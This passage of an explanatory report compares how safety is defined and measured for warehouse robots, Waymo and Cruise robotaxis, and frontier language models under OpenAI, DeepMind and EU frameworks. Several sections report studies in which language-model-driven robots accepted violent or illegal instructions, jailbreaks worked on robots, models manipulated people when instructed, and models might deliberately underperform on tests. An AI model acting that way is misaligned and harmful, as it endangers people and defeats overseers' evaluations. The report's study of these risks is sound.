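California passed a law on warehouse quotas in 2021, and New York followed. A federal bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 would ban dangerous quotas and require employers to disclose any others, according to Senator Markey's office (2024). The bill would also let OSHA write ergonomic standards again, The Nation (2024) reported. Amazon union members at one New York warehouse won a state investigation after injuries there, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

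Labor law can regulate the person who sets the quota, which a robot standard for suppliers cannot do. But inspectors usually arrive after people have been hurt, and their findings don't require robot designers to test anything. Some lists of AI failures also include workplace injuries. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes an investigation by the news organization Reveal that found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others in each of four years.

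### Measuring how safe people feel

A robot can also make someone tense or afraid. *Industrial Robotics and the Future of Work* (2025), a commentary in an occupational-medicine journal, lists physical injury, psychosocial risks and the organization of work among the dangers of industrial robots. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tried to measure such reactions since the 2000s. They call a person's sense of not being in danger "perceived safety".

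The usual tool is a questionnaire. Bartneck and colleagues published the best known, the Godspeed questionnaire, in 2009. After meeting a robot, people rate their emotional state from 1 to 5 on three scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. Researchers reverse any scale on which a high number means less comfort, then average the answers. To measure workload, they often use NASA's Task Load Index, which covers six things, including effort, frustration and time pressure. The time pressure question is the closest of these to Candace Dixon's problem.

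Other studies measure physical responses. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the fingers can pick up a sudden fright that someone doesn't mention afterwards. Heart rate and muscle tension also change under stress, but they change with lifting and excitement too, which makes them difficult to interpret in a warehouse. Researchers can also watch how people behave, such as how much room they leave between themselves and the robot.

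Such measures are good for comparing two designs. In 2015 Lasota and Shah, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 20 people do an assembly task beside a robot arm that either planned its path around them or took its normal route and stopped if they got too close. When the arm planned around them, people finished about 6 percent faster, stayed about 15 percent further from it and said they felt safer. A manufacturer could use such a result to choose how the arm should move. ISO 13482 calls for roughly this kind of choice when it lists mental stress as a hazard of personal care robots.

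A short session can't show whether someone will be worn out after two years. People can also feel safe when they aren't. In the 1980s Sanderson and colleagues worried that workers who got comfortable with a robot would pay less attention to its dangers, and such workers would presumably score very well on the Godspeed scales. There is also no agreed score above which fear counts as excessive. Measures of perceived safety are therefore more useful for improving a design than for deciding whether it passes.

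### Robots that take instructions in words

Since about 2022, researchers have connected language models to robots, so that someone can ask for a task in ordinary words and the model works out the steps. There was little reason for the older standards to cover what a robot should do if someone told it to steal a purse, because an industrial arm repeated a program that engineers had assessed in advance.

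In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested language models on decisions a robot might have to make. Hundt and others had already found that an existing robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races. But that study used a small set of tasks unlike most of what robots do around people.

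The new tests of discrimination gave the models descriptions of people that mentioned traits such as race, religion, nationality or disability. The models then had to decide, for example, how close the robot should come, what facial expression it should show, whom it should rescue and how it should help at home. Some models labeled "mute" and "gypsy" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" or "European" people. A tester can't detect this kind of failure from a single encounter. A robot that keeps two meters from a visitor may be behaving well, and the problem appears only when the tester changes the visitor's religion and the distance changes too.

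A second set of tests checked whether models would accept dangerous, violent or illegal instructions. Models accepted some, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid. A robot could take someone's crutches without approaching any limit on force or pressure, and leave that person unable to get out of the room. The tests covered only the models' written answers, and a real robot might have failed to carry out the plan. The models are also now well out of date. Still, the results identified failures for developers to check for that contact tests would not have suggested.

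Google DeepMind addressed a related problem in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what an action means, not only on where the robot's arm is. It covers Nelson Shea's earlier question about a weak robot with a knife. By then, researchers had also shown that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, could work on commercial robots.

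The paper's benchmark, ASIMOV, is named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who invented laws for robots. When an interviewer asked about those laws in 2009, roboticists objected that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models make that objection much weaker. DeepMind's researchers used images of real scenes and hospital injury reports to generate situations in which a robot might do something undesirable. They then compared models' judgments of the possible actions with people's judgments.

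They also gave the models constitutions, or written rules of behavior. A model could generate rules from the examples, and an automatic procedure then amended those that were too crude. A rule against handling knives, for instance, would need an exception for chopping vegetables. The best generated constitution agreed with people's judgments 84.3 percent of the time, outperforming both human-written constitutions and no constitution. That figure is useful for comparing rules, but it would be alarmingly low for a robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day in someone's kitchen. In September 2025 DeepMind released a second version of the benchmark with video, better coverage of rare situations and new types of questions.

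Both projects combined categories from two fields.

| What the tests look for | Where the category came from | What is new with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AI ethics and language-model safety | The robot can act on a stereotype by keeping its distance or refusing help |
| Obeying violent or illegal requests | Language-model safety | The model can carry out the request as well as write about it |
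| Jailbreaks | Language-model security | A typed prompt can lead to physical damage |
| Injury during ordinary tasks | Robotics and product safety | The danger can depend on the object, such as a knife or a hot pan |
| Personal distance | Human-robot interaction | A model, not an engineer, may choose the distance |

Language-model researchers brought social harm into robot testing far more quickly than the standards committees had, largely because they could test for it cheaply with text, without a robot. They also carried over their habit of judging one request or scene at a time. "Hand me the next part" is a harmless request, and a model would be right to accept it. To catch Candace Dixon's injury, a test would have to count the racks the robot delivered over a shift and compare the total with a limit such as Project Elderwand's.

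## Robotaxis on city streets, 2023–2026: harms outside the crash count

By 2023 Waymo and Cruise were running robotaxis, taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, on the streets of San Francisco. Arguments about their safety now focus mainly on how many injury crashes they have per million miles, compared with human drivers in the same places. Waymo's latest reported figure is 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Sataua (2026) cites it in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, an article about California's decision to ban Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

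### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes its data and its method. For its own cars, it counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, using the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of the miles people drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then raises the human figure because about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because some parts of a city have far more crashes per mile than others.

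The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if the analyst compared it with one crash in 200 miles.

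| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,020 injury crashes. Its cars had about 180.

The result holds up against the obvious objections. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would drop to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be 74 percent. The airbag figures don't use this correction. Human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars, but a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with recent models only and still found 90 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo's researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently *Comparison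 of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

Independent research has also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read the reports of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. It had 68 percent fewer crashes worth reporting to the police overall, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco.

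There is good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt far fewer people per mile on city streets than the average local driver does. The evidence doesn't extend to freeways, and it can't settle much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed on the road, so at that rate only three or four deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has covered. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so some of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo uses a separate safety case before each release to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and says the comparison isn't meant to establish that.

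### Blocked fire engines and closed roads

Firefighters in San Francisco were among the first to complain about harms other than crashes. Koopman and Widen report that the city's emergency responders had recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and that the fire department's total later rose to 74. Often the car had stopped because its software couldn't work out how to proceed. Stopping is sensible if the only danger is a collision, but not in front of a fire engine. Nobody has definitely traced an injury to any of these cases, and a crash count would omit nearly all of them, however long they delayed responders.

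Citing an article in Forbes, Koopman and Widen add that 11 of the 74 cases, including a collision with a fire truck, happened "in the vicinity of" the Tenderloin, a small and poor district in the center of the city. Some of the 11 may have happened a few blocks outside it. They make up 15 percent of the total, a large share for such a small area. This is decent evidence that the burden was unequal, but poor evidence that the cars behaved worse in the Tenderloin, because the district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. If it accounted for 15 percent of the city's fire calls, robotaxis would be no more likely to obstruct a given call there than anywhere else, though its residents would still have to put up with more of the delays than people in quieter neighborhoods.

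By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus, and Waymo recalled its software. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, but the law forbids it because a child may be about to step into the road. Koopman and Widen describe a 2023 crash in which a Tesla with its driving automation switched on hit a child getting off a bus.

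In the worst robotaxi case, on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then lost track of where she was and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. In a crash count, this is one collision with a serious injury, just as it would have been if the car had stayed where it was. Cruise tried to present it as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen thought this missed the point, because a car that has just hit someone should not move until it knows where that person is.

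Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without an operator, as a paper for the California State Assembly notes, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The favorable statistics leave Cruise out. The IIHS researchers found 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police but had no mileage data for the company, so they calculated a crash rate only for Waymo. The finding that robotaxis are safer than people therefore applies only to Waymo, the company that did best.

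On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents that involved no crashes. On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) places that incident on Highway 280. The DMV's spokesperson cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The incursions had continued after similar events on May 18 led to restrictions and a recall of nearly 4,000 cars.

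Waymo replied, correctly, that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore could not have affected the 82 percent figure, which covers only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. They also happened on freeways, which the comparison excludes.

### Koopman's case against averages

In 2024, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor, had drawn a general argument from such cases. Waymo and Cruise promoted a test called positive risk balance, under which a car is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than a human driver. Koopman and Widen thought a car could pass that test and still be unacceptable, for three main reasons.

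A lower total can hide a shift of risk from some people to others. In one thought experiment, a technology halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, 7,500 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 20,000, of whom 15,000 would be pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would drop from 32,500 to 5,000. People in cars would welcome the change, but pedestrians would have good reason to object, especially those too poor to own a car.

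Koopman and Widen also object to careless driving that reduces harm on average. Tesla once programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and had to recall the feature in 2022. Even if a study found that rolling stops prevented more rear-end collisions than they caused injuries, a person who rolled through a stop sign and hit somebody would still be negligent, and no court would excuse them for having driven well all year. Koopman and Widen want to hold companies to the same rule.

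Koopman and Widen's other concern is what a car does outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. A human driver who has been told not to use a feature in heavy rain will notice the rain. A car without a driver has to detect such conditions itself, and it may not be able to. If its training data contained few people in yellow clothing, for example, it might not recognize that a construction worker in yellow is directing traffic, or even that the worker is a person. Koopman and Widen also asked what robotaxis would do in a power failure, after an overloaded phone network had stranded a line of Cruise cars in 2023. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections across the city.

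They proposed new definitions to cover all this.

| Term | Existing definition | Koopman and Widen's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | UL 4600: harm to people, animals, property or the environment | Any adverse outcome, which adds damage to the system itself and costs that fall on the rest of society |
| Risk | ISO 26262: the probability of harm combined with its severity | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
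| Safety constraint | None | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system |
| Acceptable | UL 4600: good enough to achieve the overall risk set out in the safety case | Meets every safety constraint, as a safety case shows |
| Safety case | UL 4600: an argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment | An argument that the engineering has met a comprehensive set of constraints, with no given environment to limit it |

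Low average risk is still one constraint here, among several. The more radical change is the reference to "patterns", which would let a safety engineer count 74 minor delays as one serious problem. Scoring each event separately, as ISO 26262 does, gives 74 results near the bottom of the scale.

Koopman and Widen admit that some of the constraints they propose could make a car less safe on average. Their list of safety problems is also very broad and includes robotaxis drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. That is a fair concern, but it belongs to transport policy, and engineers who have to answer for it may have less time to work on how cars handle stop signs. It is unclear, too, whose requirements should take priority when stakeholders disagree.

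On the other hand, many of the constraints would be easy to test. Koopman and Widen suggest rules of behavior rather than expecting a carmaker to analyze how a whole city works. For example, a car would pull out of the traffic lane whenever a fire truck has its siren on, or avoid a street where another robotaxi has just got stuck. Engineers can check the first rule on a test track in an afternoon. The Tenderloin problem is much harder to turn into a rule for a car.

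### Who the cameras miss

A car could also put some people at greater risk without anyone noticing if it detected them less reliably than others. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson and colleagues at Georgia Tech had people label pedestrians in a public set of driving images as lighter- or darker-skinned, then ran standard detection programs on the images. The programs were roughly five percentage points less accurate at detecting darker-skinned pedestrians. Neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the gap.

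In 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors from published research. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower for children than for adults and about 7.5 points lower for people with dark skin. The later journal version reported a similar age gap and put less emphasis on skin tone.

These results are a good reason to test robotaxis, but they are weak evidence of how robotaxis perform. The researchers used detectors from academic papers because companies don't share theirs. Those detectors used single camera images, whereas a Waymo car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and depends far less on skin color. A car's cameras also capture the same person in many frames as it approaches, so missing them in one frame may not matter. Labelers could make out people's skin tone in relatively few images, and they can get it wrong.

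The finding on age is harder to dismiss. The programs may well miss children because they are small and take up fewer pixels, but that explanation doesn't make children any safer. Lidar has a similar limitation, since fewer laser pulses land on a smaller body.

Crash data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are equally safe for pedestrians of all ages and skin tones. The cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against about 93 expected at the human rate. That is a very good result for pedestrians as a whole, but 7 crashes are too few to compare these groups. As the cars get safer, it takes longer to collect enough crashes for that comparison, so a regulator who wanted to know would have to ask for tests.

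### Do fewer injuries outweigh the rest?

Waymo's defenders can reply that these harms are small compared with some 840 injury crashes avoided, and on the available numbers they are right. In the Bay Area alone, Waymo's rates imply about 30 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Blocked fire engines and similar incidents would have to have caused about 30 such injuries or deaths to cancel that out, and none is confirmed in the fire department's 74 cases. Waymo has driven most of its miles since those cases, so the current number could be a good deal higher, but it would have to be enormously higher to offset the crashes avoided.

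Even if Waymo draws passengers from buses and trains, total injury crashes still fall as long as more than about 18 percent of its miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven. The rest are extra miles, because the passenger would have taken public transport or the car is driving empty. Each million Waymo miles adds 0.67 injury crashes, and each million human-driven miles replaced removes 3.77. This calculation ignores what happens if a city cuts bus services because robotaxis have taken the passengers.

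Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation modeling study in which deploying cars now that were slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Reimer argues that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people before companies expand them, but a city that waited for that would have more injuries in the meantime.

All of this supports letting robotaxis drive, but it is a weaker argument for tolerating a particular fault, because a car can avoid hitting pedestrians without entering construction zones. California's order closed only the freeways. Waymo still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, mostly either outside the state, in places like Phoenix and Austin, or on the streets where its record is best. For freeways, the company had no published comparison to weigh against the DMV's evidence.

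An average is also a poor guide to faults that a whole fleet shares. When one human driver enters a construction site by mistake, the next driver probably won't. But three Waymo cars did so on the same day, presumably because they run the same software, and every other car in the fleet may do the same until somebody fixes the fault. No road workers had been hit so far, and the injury rate would not have risen until someone was.

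### What companies have to report

Federal rules focus on crashes. Under an order NHTSA first issued in 2021, a company must report a crash if its automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash met at least one of several criteria. These include a death, a person taken to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle needing a tow, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and property damage above a threshold. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly, according to a later NHTSA notice.

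An amendment in June 2025 added a damage threshold for reporting. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another driver bumping a robotaxi and causing less than $1,000 of damage, which companies no longer need to report. The change was reasonable, because companies had been filing reports on cars that scraped their undersides entering a parking lot, and IIHS had to discard hundreds of redundant records before counting.

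NHTSA's crash reporting has more serious gaps. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, illegally passes a school bus or drives through a construction site without hitting anything, the incident goes unreported. Companies don't have to report their mileage either, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't disclose it. The form also omitted zip codes for a few months in 2025, and without them researchers would struggle to check whether crashes are concentrated in districts like the Tenderloin. The reports that companies do file can leave out important facts. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the October 2023 collision didn't mention that the car had dragged the woman, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

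California has gone further. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require companies to report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out. These rules cover much of what San Francisco's firefighters had been recording on their own.

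Federal officials have also started to treat such events as safety problems. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Transportation Department as calling a car that can't interact safely with first responders "a danger to the general public." A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road.

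A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would identify skills that an automated car must demonstrate in "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. A mock school bus, a row of traffic cones, or a child-sized dummy would suit such a test well.

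## Frontier language models, 2023–2026: thresholds for severe harm

In December 2023, about a year after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published a short list of dangerous abilities that it would test its models for before release. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". It sorted these risks into four categories, and OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each.

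| Category | Medium | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes hackers much faster, for example twice as fast at key tasks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps experts create a known threat | Lets anyone create a known threat, or helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one |
| Persuasion | Is as convincing as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
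| Autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources | Survives and copies itself with little instruction, or does AI research on its own |

OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought every rating down to medium or lower, and would stop developing it if any rating stayed critical.

DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy mostly listed harms, such as stereotypes and leaked secrets. OpenAI instead listed model abilities, which a company can test internally before anyone is hurt. It wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It said the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

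These policies apply to frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. By 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.)

### Five criteria for getting on the list

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave little explanation of why a risk belonged on its list. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it that April, set out five criteria. If a capability creates a risk that meets all five, OpenAI makes it a tracked category, tests for it before major releases and prepares safeguards. OpenAI credited part of the idea to Meta (2025), which had published four very similar criteria two months earlier. OpenAI added the requirement that the risk be "measurable".

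For a risk to count as plausible, someone must be able to describe a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm. A general suspicion that a very capable model might be dangerous is not enough.

The harm must be measurable, meaning that a test exists whose results closely track the potential for that harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI's tests cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals.

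A harm counts as severe only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 900 people would not qualify unless it also gravely injured many more or did economic damage on that scale.

An outcome is **net new** only if people could not already achieve it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline. A fixed date is sensible because otherwise each dangerous model released would make the next one look less new.

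A severe harm is **instantaneous or irremediable** if people feel it at once or if nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun. The reasoning is that society can correct slow, reversible harms after noticing them, so developers should prepare in advance for the other kinds. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body that OpenAI consults, gives much the same reason for treating a few risks specially.

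A risk that fails any one criterion is excluded, however strongly it meets the others. This is stricter than FMEA, in which a high occurrence score can offset a low severity score.

### Four harms put to the test

The table applies the criteria to four harms. The bottom row shows OpenAI's own decisions, and OpenAI's decision to track biological weapons also implied every "yes" in that column. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria but never said which one it failed. The other answers in the table are therefore an interpretation.

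| | Biological attack | Mass persuasion | Emotional dependence | Discriminatory hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, for instance through elections | For individuals yes, for thousands unclear | Yes, if lost pay adds up |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Partly, and only over months | Yes, with matched applications |
| Severe | Yes | At the highest level of skill | Unclear | Only as a total over many years |
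| Net new | Yes | At the highest level of skill | Partly | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| **OpenAI's decision** | Tracked | Removed in 2025 | Left to work outside the framework | Left to work outside the framework |

Discriminatory hiring most clearly fails the criteria for the list. Employers discriminated long before 2021, each rejection does limited damage, and a court can award compensation. It is also probably the easiest of the four to measure, since a tester can submit the same application under two names, so difficulty of testing can't explain why it is left off.

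Emotional dependence does not meet the criterion because its harms accumulate too slowly. A death is irreversible, but the criterion applies to the severe outcome as a whole, which here would mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A company that noticed the first few could change its product before the rest happened. This is a fair reason to treat dependence differently from a pandemic, provided someone is tracking the early cases.

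Persuasion is a less clear-cut case, because the argument for removing it is much stronger for the models of 2025 than for those the top rating was meant to catch. Propaganda usually takes weeks or months to work, and opponents can answer it in the meantime. A model that writes like a competent columnist also adds little to what a political party could already buy in 2021. But in 2023 OpenAI described persuasion at the top rating, "critical", as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds both severe and new. The harm may also be irremediable, because a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything could convince them that nothing needed fixing.

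The last criterion counts against all three excluded harms, and against cumulative harms in general, because they are rarely instantaneous and usually leave time to respond.

OpenAI created five "research categories" for abilities that failed the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, such as deliberately underperforming on tests. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. OpenAI could have moved persuasion there too while researchers worked on better tests, but removed it altogether.

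### "Not the be-all, end-all of safety"

OpenAI mainly defended the framework by saying that it had never covered all of the company's safety work. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". The high threshold was supposed to keep lesser risks from drawing attention away from the worst ones.

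OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. The framework itself added that many problems of persuasion needed solutions across society. For example, OpenAI supported state bills on labeling the origin of digital content. The company also said it was still studying emotional well-being and bias in its products.

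Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's decision in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. This is in effect an objection to the severity criterion, which counts victims regardless of who they are. Oren Etzioni, founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception just as language models were becoming more persuasive.

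Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said it would be troubling if companies dropped risks from their rules just as their systems were "inching up" on those risks. Nothing in OpenAI's published framework shows that the company dropped risks for this reason, but outsiders could not rule it out because OpenAI did not publish its reasoning for each criterion.

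An AI safety researcher at another organization, who asked to remain anonymous, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's approach seemed reasonable. The researcher said persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. One study illustrates the ambiguity. Conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they had believed, but the model would have scored as more dangerous on a test of persuasive power alone.

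OpenAI was right that a company can deal with a harm outside its catastrophe framework. In late 2025, for instance, it added emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. But when a model reaches the "high" level in a category the framework tracks, a group of senior staff must review whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has promised not to release the model until they are. Persuasion is no longer in the framework, so no result on it can hold up a release under the framework. OpenAI can still ban an account that runs a propaganda campaign, but only after the campaign has started.

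### Google DeepMind puts manipulation back

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added a version of it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

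DeepMind also thought that manipulation causes harm slowly, but it used speed to decide how strong the protection should be, whereas OpenAI used it to decide whether a risk should be on the list at all. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to demand very expensive protection against theft of the model. It recommends the same level of security as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. DeepMind's approach seems better, because a company can test for a slow harm without treating it as an emergency.

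DeepMind then needed a way to measure manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded participants' views, then randomly assigned each participant to use no AI, a model given a goal but not explicitly told to manipulate, or a model explicitly told to manipulate. Afterwards the researchers measured participants' views again and gave them a decision, such as how to invest in a simulated market or which dietary supplement to choose. They also counted the manipulative tactics in the transcripts.

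The models used manipulative tactics most often when told to, and they were least successful on health topics. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a developer can't test a model on investments and assume the result holds for elections. King also warned that behavior in a laboratory may not predict behavior outside it.

These studies weaken the argument that nobody can test for manipulation before release, and DeepMind has used the method on its Gemini 3 Pro model. But they cost more than an automatic test and don't establish how large a change in people's choices would count as severe harm. DeepMind still calls its manipulation level "exploratory". The studies also test for a change in a stranger's opinion on a particular question, so they could miss a person who has slowly come to depend on a chatbot without changing any opinion.

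### Europe's four risks

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

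Civil society groups had contested this list for months. Earlier drafts put large-scale discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights on a second list that developers could treat as optional. The drafters argued from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a model's "high-impact capabilities". They reasoned that a risk was systemic only if it came from a model being unusually capable, and that much weaker models can also discriminate.

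CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that companies' large-scale use of these models would greatly amplify old risks, even where the models had no new abilities. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) pointed out that the same legal definition mentions fundamental rights, and that risks to those rights are linked to how developers train their models. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* added that discrimination was already happening, whereas some of the mandatory risks were still theoretical.

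Both sides had some support in the text of the law, but the groups had the stronger argument about scale. If a million employers use the same mediocre model to sort applications, they may all turn down the same people, which managers with different biases would not do. The drafters could reply that employers choose to use the model for hiring, and that the AI Act has separate rules for hiring software.

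The final code was a compromise. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and give particular attention to the four named risks. Developers must therefore consider discrimination, but they may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of their model.

### OpenAI's second framework

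In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complied with the European code and a new Californian law. The framework covers the four risks named in the code (cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) but not discrimination or anything else from the code's broader list. This suggests that the named risks influenced developers much more than the instruction to look for others did.

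Manipulation was thus back on an OpenAI list, but in less detail than the other three risks. For those, OpenAI set out three tiers of capability with examples, and estimated how likely and how severe the harm would be. It set no tiers for manipulation, called its approach "exploratory", and said that monitoring after release might deal with these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring over model testing makes some sense here. Its definition of manipulation focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The danger often comes from the many fake accounts that spread a campaign's message, and no test of the model alone would reveal them. Robot makers faced a similar limit because the buyer sets the pace of the production line. But monitoring can detect a campaign only once it is running, and outsiders depend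 on OpenAI to tell them what it found.

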